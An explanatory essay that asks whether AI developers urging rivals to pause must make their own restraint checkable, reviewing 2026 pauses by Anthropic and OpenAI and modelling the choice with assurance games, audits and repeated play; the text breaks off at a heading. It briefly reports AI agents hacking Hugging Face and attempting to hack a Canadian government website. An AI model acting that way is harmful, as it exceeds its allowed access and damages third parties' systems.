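# Must an AI developer that asks rivals for restraint make its own restraint checkable?

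## What would a rival need to see?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large amount of it. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). Amodei also asked in the essay for legislation to slow down the leading developers.

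Suppose someone who plans training runs at a competing company reads this. She would want to know whether the run has really not begun, whether Anthropic ever meant to begin it in November, and whether its computers are now busy with something just as useful. She has little more than Amodei's word on all of this. If she wrongly trusts him, her company may slow down while Anthropic pulls ahead, but if she wrongly doubts him, she helps prolong a race that her own company may also want to slow.

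A developer that asks others to hold back may owe them something better than its word. Whether it does is a moral question that depends on two more practical ones: what better evidence would look like and who could use it.

### Why developers race, and why one might offer to stop

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. They sell access to their models, and customers, investors and researchers tend to go to the company with the best one. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

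A company can sincerely fear the AI race and still believe it has a reason besides money to stay near the front. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry toward safer practice through the people it recruits and the example it sets, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

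A developer that asks rivals for restraint may offer to slow down if they do. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a trend toward recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of pausing before then, but PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* that the company would slow down or stop only if other frontier developers did so under verifiable conditions. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) relayed Anthropic's reasoning that a company that stopped alone would mainly hand the lead to somebody else.

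By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort along these lines. Pacing here means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, has voiced the same worry. In a statement published on the day of Anthropic's announcement, it said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

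Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, the usual name for it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so a developer keeps racing even when it is certain that its rival has stopped. In an assurance game, each side prefers joint restraint to everything else but would rather race than hold back alone, so a developer holds back if it is sure its rival will, and otherwise races.

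Axios goes on to say that everyone may be safer slowing down together and that whoever slows alone risks defeat. Both facts fit both games equally well. The games differ only in what a developer would do if it knew that the others had stopped. Anthropic's conditional offer suggests an assurance game, but a company that meant to keep racing regardless would have good reason to make the same offer.

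### When a claim is fit for checking

Restraint here means holding back, for safety, from a step in AI development or release that the developer could take. A restraint claim is a developer's statement that it is holding back in a specified way. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the claimant does not fully control. Assurance is a party's justified belief that the others will hold back if it does. Verification supports assurance but does not guarantee it, because a rival may establish that a training run has not begun today and still have no good grounds for believing that it won't begin next month.

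Well before the pauses of 2026, people were asking whether AI developers could verify their rivals' conduct. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) lists questions that different parties might want answered. A user might want to know whether a translation system keeps documents private. A regulator might want to trace what led to an autonomous vehicle's crash. A developer might want to know whether it can verify that its competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage".

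Brundage and colleagues defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. This is a modest standard. A claim must be able to turn out false, but it doesn't need mathematical proof, and some claims can be better supported than others. Many developers fail the first requirement because, as Brundage and colleagues observed, claims about AI development are often too vague to assess with public information. "We are pacing ourselves" is compatible with almost any conduct. Anthropic's announcement does better because it names a stage of work and a length of time, although "next model" leaves some room for argument about which runs count.

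A rule that a developer publishes in advance is easier to check than a delay it announces afterwards, because outsiders who hear only about the delay must also trust the developer about the original schedule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, asked for something like this when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

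Brundage and colleagues also argued that developers come under more pressure to cut corners for a competitive edge when nobody can check their claims. They compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind a plane rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety. They acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, and that the power to verify would not by itself make developers responsible. They wrote mainly about systems that developers do build. A restraint claim often concerns a system that a developer has not built, and evidence about that is harder to find.

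### What the claim is about

A single announcement may include different kinds of claims. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* mentions a hold on the general release of new models, the postponed pretraining and a limit on how Anthropic may use a new model internally. A rival would need a different way to check each one.

Claims about a finished model are the easiest to check. A developer may claim that it is keeping a model off the market, or that a model is too weak to help with some dangerous task. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale. To find out what a withheld model can do, an assessor needs access to it. Access is most of what she needs, because the model stays the same while she works and she can repeat a test that gave a puzzling result. She also has to be sure that the developer has given her the model the claim is about.

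Claims about a training process are harder to check. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives examples from reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI wrote that it now requires monitoring of all RL training with tools for models above a certain capability. When the monitoring raises an alert of the highest priority, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A finished model holds little evidence of whether anyone monitored its training this way, so an assessor has to work from logs that the developer keeps.

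A rival would also need to see how a developer uses its models internally. Amodei said that after training each model that "advances the frontier" Anthropic would wait 14 days before applying it to research on making future models more capable. Customers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had waited, but a rival has reason to care because a strong model that works on its own successor can make the next generation arrive sooner. To check the rule, an assessor would need to know who ran the model during those two weeks and for what purpose. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but detailed blog post, points out that safety and security work is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as such work and what counts as capabilities work. So an assessor with complete logs might still disagree with the company about what a job was for.

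Claims that something has not been done are the hardest to check. OpenAI made one in the August post when it wrote that its largest planned frontier RL run "remains on hold", and Anthropic's claim to have postponed pretraining is another. One good piece of evidence may be enough to show that something happened, but to show that it didn't, a developer has to account for every place where it could have. An inspector who finds one data centre idle has learned nothing about the next one, or about machines that the developer rents from another company. Her findings can also go out of date quickly, since computers that are idle on Monday can be training a model on Tuesday. The wording of the claim matters more than usual too, because a developer that truthfully denies training a larger model may be training a smaller and better one, or training an old one further.

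*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers developers who have promised to follow a safety case, a structured argument that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Inspectors can check a declared training process by re-running parts of the computation and comparing the results with what the developer reported. They would need a separate way to check that no other AI development is going on outside the declared process, because re-running declared work can't show that. The paper's outlook for both checks is fairly hopeful, but only "if the right technologies were developed".

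These kinds of claims overlap. The 14-day rule concerns internal use and is also a promise not to do something, so an assessor faces the difficulty of both determining what the use was for and confirming that something did not happen.

### Four ways of being checked

The weakest support for a restraint claim is the developer's own word. This is not strictly verification, because the developer controls all of the evidence, but it can carry some weight when lying would put the developer at risk. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in pretraining in the filing for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The blogger therefore accepts that "something was moved", but not that outsiders know what was moved or when.

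A rival could next look at what is visible from outside, since a developer cannot entirely hide its product releases, hiring, chip purchases and electricity use. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* says that the massive computing infrastructure behind frontier AI complicates any effort to monitor a slowdown. That seems right about what the infrastructure is being used for, though buildings of that size are hard to conceal. From the road, a data centre training a new model may look much like one serving customers with an old model. Release dates are public and exact, but they lag behind training. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, as Tech Trenches records, but those models had been through pretraining some time before, so their release is no evidence about whether another run started that month.

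A trusted third party can examine what other outsiders cannot. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, to review internal data and interview staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic might not have volunteered that finding, which is a point in favor of outside review. But the finding is about the speed of progress, and a rival who wants to know whether a particular training run has begun would need METR or a similar group to check that specifically. The rival would also need to trust the assessor's competence and independence, and to know how much the developer had let it see. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks developers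 have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

A rival could inspect the developer directly instead of relying on a third party. States have done this with weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. A competitor's engineers would know what to look for in a data centre and would have a strong motive to look hard. Direct inspection would give a rival the strongest evidence available short of running the developer's computers itself, but it would also require the developer to reveal more than any other arrangement.

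### Rivals, the public and governments

That ranking holds for a rival. A member of the public might well prefer the nonprofit's report to the competitor's, since a competitor could exaggerate what it found or collude with the company it inspected. Brundage and colleagues named regulators, the public and other developers as groups to whom a developer might want to demonstrate responsible behaviour, and the same evidence will not satisfy all of them.

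Rivals have the expertise to read training logs and resource records, and they mainly want to learn what the other company is training, how capable the result will be and when it will arrive. Motive hardly matters to them in the short run. If Anthropic had postponed its run for lack of chips, a competitor would have gained the same six weeks. Motive matters a good deal to the public, who are deciding whether to believe a company that presents itself as careful. But they cannot read the logs, so they need a plain verdict from somebody with no stake in the answer. A government can demand documents, keep them secret and punish false statements. But a Chinese developer, for example, has little reason to slow down just because an American agency has seen classified evidence and says it is satisfied.

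Some of the evidence could help thieves or competitors. Amodei said that the delay had helped Anthropic to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is safe to publish, but an outsider can learn very little from it. With the full list, a government's experts could judge whether the work was serious, but a thief could also learn where the company's systems tend to be weak. Training records pose a similar problem, since competitors may be able to copy a developer's work from a log detailed enough to prove what it did.

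Even proving a date can be awkward. If Anthropic could show beyond doubt that it would start no pretraining before January, a rival that wanted joint restraint would learn that it could safely wait, but one that wanted to win would learn how many weeks it had to get ahead.

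## Could outsiders check the pauses announced in 2026?

A developer that announces a pause claims that it is not taking some step, such as releasing a model or starting a training run, and that it would have taken that step by now if not for safety concerns. The pause counts as restraint only if both claims are true, because a company that never planned an autumn release gives up nothing by skipping one.

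OpenAI and Anthropic each announced several pauses or delays in the second half of 2026. Outsiders could check the first claim for some of them, but had very little evidence on the second claim for any.

### Models kept off the market

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. Anyone could check in October whether the model was on sale, so customers would have noticed if OpenAI had reversed its decision.

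The planned date is harder to confirm. The Wall Street Journal reported it, which is better than having only the company's word, but readers could not see the schedule or the test results. They also could not see whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model in their own research, which would matter to a rival at least as much as whether the model was on sale.

Outsiders could see only part of the hold that Anthropic says it placed on its Mythos model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months. Tech Trenches dates the hold from February to June, and records that in April Anthropic publicly called the model too dangerous for general use. From then on, outsiders could see that the model existed and was unavailable to them. For February and March, they rely on Amodei's account, which he gave in October.

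Anthropic has since announced another hold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Its last such release was only three weeks earlier, so an outsider could not yet have told the pause from an ordinary gap between releases. The scope is also unclear. Tech Trenches describes a hold on "some newer models" until Anthropic improves the automated filters that catch harmful requests. Unless Anthropic has named the models on hold, outsiders won't know whether a model it releases in the meantime was one of them.

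### The August training pauses

In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then paused some of its training, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a hold on its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and a two-week pause in "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models. OpenAI wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that the hold had lasted until 28 August.

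Outsiders could see almost nothing of these pauses. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause after it had begun, so nobody outside could watch it from the start. The term "deployment-focused" seems to exclude reinforcement learning that OpenAI did for research, and OpenAI decided which runs belonged in which category. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) calls the hold on the biggest run an expensive decision. It may well have been, but the expense depends on what OpenAI did with the computers in the meantime, which outsiders don't know.

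Product releases gave no hint of a pause. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its best model yet, on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold. Safety testers examined Astra, and 80,000 Hours reports that they told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe. But testing a model's behaviour could not show them which training runs stood idle in August.

In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and had halted external cyber evaluations. The environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, and the evaluations test how well a model can hack. Only Anthropic knew which environments it classed as higher-risk and whether they were running.

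A pause in evaluations is a little easier to check if other companies helped run them, because a rival or regulator can ask those companies as well as the developer. Anthropic did use outside firms for such work. Hindustan Times reports that in its prospectus, Anthropic blamed a third-party testing partner for leaving models connected to the internet during a cybersecurity test. A partner like that knows whether its own work has stopped, but not whether Anthropic has moved the work in-house or to another firm. It may also have agreed to keep quiet about its clients.

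### OpenAI's wider pause in September

By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause on "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting a model do things such as browse the web or run code.

The sentence has two readings. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI was stopping all other training of these models. If it applies to the whole list, OpenAI was stopping only training that involved tools, and pretraining, which doesn't need them, could have continued. The Associated Press reported a pause in the training of OpenAI's latest models, without the "with tool-use" qualification. An inspector would have had to ask OpenAI which reading it meant before checking anything.

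A breach of this pause might have shown up in other people's logs, because agents (models that act on their own through tools) sometimes reach systems that belong to someone else. By KTVU's dates, Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The same list has an entry for 28 September about AI agents that tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, wrote that it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled earlier activity it had traced to the company. The entry doesn't establish whether the attempts came before or after the pause began, so they are not evidence that OpenAI broke it.

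The absence of such incidents would prove much less. Most training with tools is supposed to happen in sealed environments, away from other people's computers, so outsiders would see no incidents whether OpenAI had stopped this training or was containing its agents properly.

How the pause began is much clearer than whether or how it ended. OpenAI gave no end date, but said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. After Anthropic's listing in November, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that they cover GPT-6.2 and a further internal model. OpenAI had evidently pretrained both by then. But the figures measure only pretraining, so they don't show whether OpenAI had resumed training with tools.

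### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

Anthropic disclosed its delay twice, first in the S-1, the share registration document it filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October. In the passage that Tech Trenches quotes, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" delayed the pretraining of a new base model by "more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. Amodei's essay of 30 November then said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and gave better alignment as an additional reason. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if its progress by January was not good enough.

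The two accounts are compatible, since six weeks is more than a month, but neither specifies the delay very precisely. Amodei's description would fit a run that moved from 30 November to 11 January, a delay of exactly six weeks, or one that moved from 1 November to 31 January, a delay of thirteen. If the delay is six weeks and ends in January, the original date was 20 November or later, so at most ten days of the delay had passed when he announced it, and the rest was still something Anthropic said it would do.

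Some of the coverage also changed Anthropic's claim, which was that the training run had not started. Hindustan Times wrote that Anthropic had paused training and then continued it. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), uses "paused" in its title, though it quotes the essay accurately. The difference between pausing a run and not starting it matters to an inspector, because only a paused run leaves a half-trained model and a log that stops on a certain day.

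Tech Trenches makes the main objection, which is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, writing as Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its time and computing power on post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a usable product. In that case, the pause would be a normal part of the cycle, and the company would have given up little by waiting.

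To rule this out, an assessor would need Anthropic's schedule as it stood before the decision, and some evidence that the data, code and chips would have been ready in November. METR's staff might have been able to see the schedule. According to Tech Trenches, they were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic must have decided on the delay before it filed the prospectus on 26 October. But they left before November, so they could not have seen during that visit whether the run began that month.

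Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied to Archimedes that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle. This is a fair objection if the developer was lying outright, because a large pretraining run needs many people, and all of them would know that the chief executive's statement was false. The objection is weaker against Archimedes's account, in which the developer presented an ordinary gap between runs as a safety measure, because employees would have seen nothing clearly false to report.

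Anthropic says it used the pause to move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow, including some who lead work on capabilities, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Outsiders could confirm some of these moves, since people post new job titles publicly and talk to former colleagues. That would be decent evidence that Anthropic is spending more on safety, but it could still be pretraining a model at the same time.

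### What the prospectus adds

Mentioning the delay in a prospectus was riskier for Anthropic than mentioning it in an essay. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue the company if its registration statement misstated a material fact, meaning one a reasonable investor would have thought important. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This legal risk is behind Tech Trenches' concession that Anthropic moved something.

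Anthropic has a legal reason to make its sentence true, but the sentence doesn't commit it to much, because "recently" and "more than a month" would fit many different schedules. The passage also appeared among the risk factors, where a company warns investors about what might go wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) summarises the warning that safety measures might slow the company's progress against competitors and affect its revenue. A company has good legal reasons to include such a warning, because investors who lose money through an undisclosed delay have an obvious complaint.

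Investors who heard about a delay that never happened would have a harder time in court, because they would have to show that they lost money as a result of the company being further ahead than it had told them. So the law probably does more to stop a company from hiding a delay than from inventing one.

A company could be liable for inventing a pause, because investors might pay more for a developer they think is careful. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei's essay came out, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. If the pause turned out to be fake, buyers who relied on the essay could sue for fraud, but they would have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

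A court or the securities regulator could also order Anthropic to hand over the original schedule, which no rival can do. That might settle the matter, but probably long after a rival has to decide in January whether to start its own run.

A second statement in the prospectus complicates the first. Anthropic told investors that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Amodei (2026) had made that call in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we" must slow the pace at which "we" improve AI models. Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise pace itself alone.

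Five weeks later the essay presented the delay under the heading "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic may have changed its mind, or its lawyers may only have wanted to stop investors from reading a policy essay as a production schedule. Either way, the liability covers a statement that Anthropic had delayed one run. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as containing no promise to delay another.

### The 14-day rule

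Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen this wait over time. The company could presumably shorten it too. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Outsiders can't tell when the 14 days begin. The wait starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, but the public usually hears about a model only when it is released, when the two weeks may be long over. Tech Trenches objects that the essay names nobody to check the wait and doesn't promise a log of which jobs used the new model. With such a log, an embedded evaluator could check compliance weeks later, because the log would record each forbidden use. The Straits Times reports that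 Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Outsiders can't check that delay either.

### Which pauses leave a trace

The table compares the pauses. Its middle column covers only whether the developer was holding back. To judge whether the developer would otherwise have gone ahead, outsiders had press reports for GPT-6.1 Astra, the prospectus for the pretraining delay, and only the developers' word for the other pauses.

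| Pause | What outsiders could see | Who else could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: deployment-focused reinforcement learning, two weeks in August | Nothing | An assessor with OpenAI's training logs |
| OpenAI: largest reinforcement-learning run, until 28 August | Nothing | An assessor with records of all large runs |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, several weeks | Nothing | An assessor with Anthropic's list of environments and its logs |
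| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | Little | Testing firms, for their own work |
| OpenAI: tool use by its most capable models, from September | Possibly a breach, if agents reached other people's systems | Owners of those systems; an assessor with OpenAI's logs |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether the model was on sale | Anyone |
| Anthropic: general release of new advanced models | Whether new models came out, though not which ones were on hold | Anyone, given a list of the models |
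| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November to January | Nothing | An assessor with the original schedule and records of all computing |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Nothing | An assessor with a log of internal use |

Outsiders can see signs of a pause when the paused step involves someone outside the developer. A release needs customers, an external test needs a testing firm, and an agent on the open internet may reach someone else's website. But pretraining needs only the developer's staff and many computers. If the developer rents the computers, their owner may notice how heavily they are being used, but not necessarily what for.

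The one public effect of postponing a training run is a later release. But outsiders can't tell from the release date alone when training began. EconoTimes, citing the prospectus, notes that frontier training can take weeks or months, and post-training and testing come after that. A model released next summer might have started training in January, as Anthropic said it would, or in November and then been delayed by problems.

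## Can restraint that nobody can check give a rival reason to hold back?

Someone who planned training runs at a competing company could check very little about the pauses of 2026, but she still had to decide how her own company should respond. She could decide without being certain that the other company was holding back. How confident she needed to be depended on what her company stood to gain if she was right and lose if she was wrong.

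A small example makes this precise. Its numbers illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate what any outcome is worth to a real developer.

### How sure is sure enough?

Two companies each decide whether to hold back or race, and neither can see the other's choice before making its own. The planner's company gets these payoffs:

| | The other company holds back | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
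| **Her company holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Her company races** | 3 | 2 |

The other company has the same payoffs seen from its own side, which makes this an assurance game.

Let p be the probability the planner assigns to the other company holding back. If her company holds back, its expected payoff is 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p. If it races, its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p ≥ 2/3.

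*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the same rule to competing AI companies. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. They use "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safe development. This is broader than a pause, but a company weighs the odds in the same way.

So a rival may still be ready to act on a claim that nobody can check. If the planner already puts p at 0.8, perhaps because she used to work with the other company's managers, she should hold back without asking for evidence. If she puts it at 0.5, she should race unless something changes her mind.

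### An announcement, then an audit

Suppose the planner starts with a 0.5 probability that the other company is holding back, and that company then announces that it is. A company that is holding back always says so. A company that is racing announces restraint 90% of the time, because its payoff is 3 if the planner believes it and holds back, and only 2 if she races.

If there were 200 such companies and half were racing, the planner would hear 100 true announcements and 90 false ones. The chance that any given announcement was true would be 100/190, or about 0.53, which is barely higher than the 0.5 chance she would have given a company of holding back before it announced anything.

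The announcement would have moved her further if fewer racing companies had been willing to make it. If only half of them did, she would hear 100 true announcements and 50 false ones, so she would put the probability that any one of them was true at exactly 2/3. A statement in a share prospectus carries extra weight for the same reason, because the legal risk deters companies from making false ones.

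The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that promises are worth little in games like this one, where each side wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* supported him with experiments in which agreements were fragile when players had a strict preference about what their opponent did. But Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found that messages produced strong coordination when players sent them before choosing their own action. So a bare announcement may do more good than the calculation suggests, at least among people in a laboratory with little at stake, though a company that could lose its market position has more reason to be suspicious.

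Suppose an auditor examines the company that made the announcement, and that the auditor clears 95% of companies that are holding back and mistakenly clears 20% of those that are racing. Then 95 of the 100 honest announcers pass, along with 18 of the 90 dishonest ones. A company that has passed is therefore telling the truth with probability 95/113, or about 0.84. That is well above 2/3, so the planner should hold back. If the company had failed the audit, her estimate would have dropped to about 0.06.

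Nearly all of the change in her estimate comes from the audit. A passed audit would have raised it from 0.5 to 0.83 without any announcement. The result also depends on her starting estimate. A more suspicious planner who began at 0.2 would reach only 0.57 after the same announcement and passed audit, and she should still race.

The audit also checks only one of the two companies. The company that passed it needs to be just as sure about the planner's company, and its own honesty gives it no evidence about its rival's.

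### When a mistake costs more

A payoff of 0 for holding back alone may be too mild. A company that falls behind might lose its best researchers and its investors, and never catch up. If that payoff is −6 instead and the others stay the same, holding back is worth 4p − 6(1 − p) and racing is still worth p + 2, so the planner should hold back only if p is at least 8/9, or about 0.89.

The same announcement and audit still bring the planner's confidence to 0.84, but that is no longer enough to justify holding back. She would be right to race, even though the other company has behaved just as well as before and offered the same evidence.

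She needs a better audit. An auditor who still cleared 95% of restrained companies would have to clear no more than about 13% of racing ones. Adding a second auditor with the same error rates would also be enough, and would raise her confidence to about 0.96, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. A company that fooled the first auditor by hiding a data centre will probably fool a second one who visits the same sites.

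### When the rival would race anyway

If the payoff for holding back alone is again 0, and the payoff for racing while the other company holds back rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the other company holds back, the planner's company gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the other company races, hers gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so p no longer matters. In a single round, verification alone therefore doesn't change her best choice, and she should race even if a perfect audit tells her for certain that the other company has stopped.

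Some writers think the AI race is like this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that each of two competing states values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. A state that pauses alone then becomes less secure, and each state cuts safety work to the minimum to move faster. This conclusion depends heavily on states caring more about their relative position than about a disaster that would hurt them both. A state or company that feared the disaster enough would face the assurance game instead.

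Verification matters if the other side can respond to what it finds. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause development, starting from a prisoner's dilemma. A country that secretly restarts gains a large advantage if it isn't caught in time. If the other country notices in time, it restarts too, and the cheater gets only the payoff of an open race. In Gan's illustrative example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating pointless.

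The answer is almost the same in the planner's example. Racing in secret is worth 5 to her company if the other company doesn't catch it in time, and 2 if it does. If the chance of being caught in time is d, racing in secret is worth 5 − 3d on average. Holding back is worth 4, so her company gains nothing by racing in secret once d reaches 1/3.

Even at that level of monitoring, Gan points out, a country that cheated would get away with it 68% of the time. That much monitoring removes the reason to cheat but gives little protection against a government that misjudges the odds. And if each country expects the other to race, both will still race.

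The time to respond to cheating may also shrink. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding computers during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The leading country has 12 months to respond if the cheating starts when the pause does, but less than six if it starts two years later. Monitors would then have to work about twice as fast to deter it.

### Cheating over many rounds

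Real developers choose repeatedly whether to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another model of two countries, treats the race as a single decision but describes a sequence of moves as more realistic. Repetition encourages restraint because a company that cheats can lose its rival's cooperation later.

Suppose that the two companies play the prisoner's dilemma every quarter. Each holds back until it catches the other racing, and from then on it races for good. Whether a company gains by cheating depends on five quantities:

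- T is the temptation payoff, which a company gets in a round when it races and the other holds back. Here it is 5.
- R is the payoff to each company in a round of joint restraint, which is 4.
- P is the payoff to each company in a round when both race, which is 2.
- δ (delta) is how much a company cares about the next round compared with this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is lower if the company is impatient or if the race may end before the next round.
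- d is the probability that a company which secretly races for one round gets caught by the end of it.

A company that cheats for one round gains T − R, which is 1. If the other company catches it, it loses R − P, which is 2, in every round after that. A loss of 2 in the next round matters as much as a loss of 2δ today, one in the round after that as much as 2δ², and so on. Added up, the later losses come to (R − P)δ/(1 − δ). The company suffers them only with probability d, so it has no reason to cheat if

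d ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / ((R − P)δ).

At δ = 0.8 this comes to 0.125, so a one-in-eight chance of being caught is enough. At δ = 0.5 the chance has to be 0.5. The auditor in the example catches 80% of racing companies, which is enough in both cases. Repeated play lets weak evidence support restraint, but if d is zero, companies gain by cheating however patient they are.

The condition gets harder to meet as a race nears its end. If there is a good chance that somebody wins in the next few months, the threat of retaliation after that deters little, and δ falls. When δ is below 1/3, the required d is greater than 1, so even certain detection would not be enough. The temptation may also grow, because a short lead near the finish could decide the race. If T rose from 5 to 8 while δ stayed at 0.8, the required chance of detection would rise from 0.125 to 0.5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic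 Risk* (2025) suggests that verification could restrain developers early in a race and still leave a sprint at the end.

Fast progress has much the same effect even if the race has no clear finish. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid development would make the companies' choice more like a single-round game, leaving them less chance to reward good behaviour or punish bad.

An agreement also becomes easier to keep if there is less to gain from cheating, which means a smaller T − R in the condition above. If a company could gain only half a point by cheating, the required detection rate would halve as well. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible agreements between states by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning.

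The rule of permanent retaliation has a serious weakness because auditors sometimes accuse the innocent. The auditor in the example fails 5% of companies that are holding back. If both companies faced this audit every quarter, a false alarm would end the agreement after about ten quarters on average, even if neither cheated. Askell and colleagues mention the value of some forgiveness for this reason. But a company that expects forgiveness has less to lose by cheating, so a more forgiving agreement needs better detection.

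### Reputation

A developer caught breaking its word may face more than retaliation from one rival. Customers may leave, regulators may look more closely, and other developers may refuse to make agreements with it. Because these consequences make getting caught worse, a lower chance of detection could be enough to deter it.

But a company that races in secret keeps its good reputation until people find out. Askell and colleagues say that reputation can support cooperation only if developers are open about what they do.

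A company's visible past actions can help the planner more than its promises. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared the two in experiments with several games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt (another name for the assurance game). When players had no good reason to believe each other's messages, seeing the other player's action in the previous round worked better than messages. So the planner can count it in OpenAI's favour that GPT-6.1 Astra stayed off the market in October, but the August training pauses add to OpenAI's reputation only if she already believes the company.

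### Costly signals

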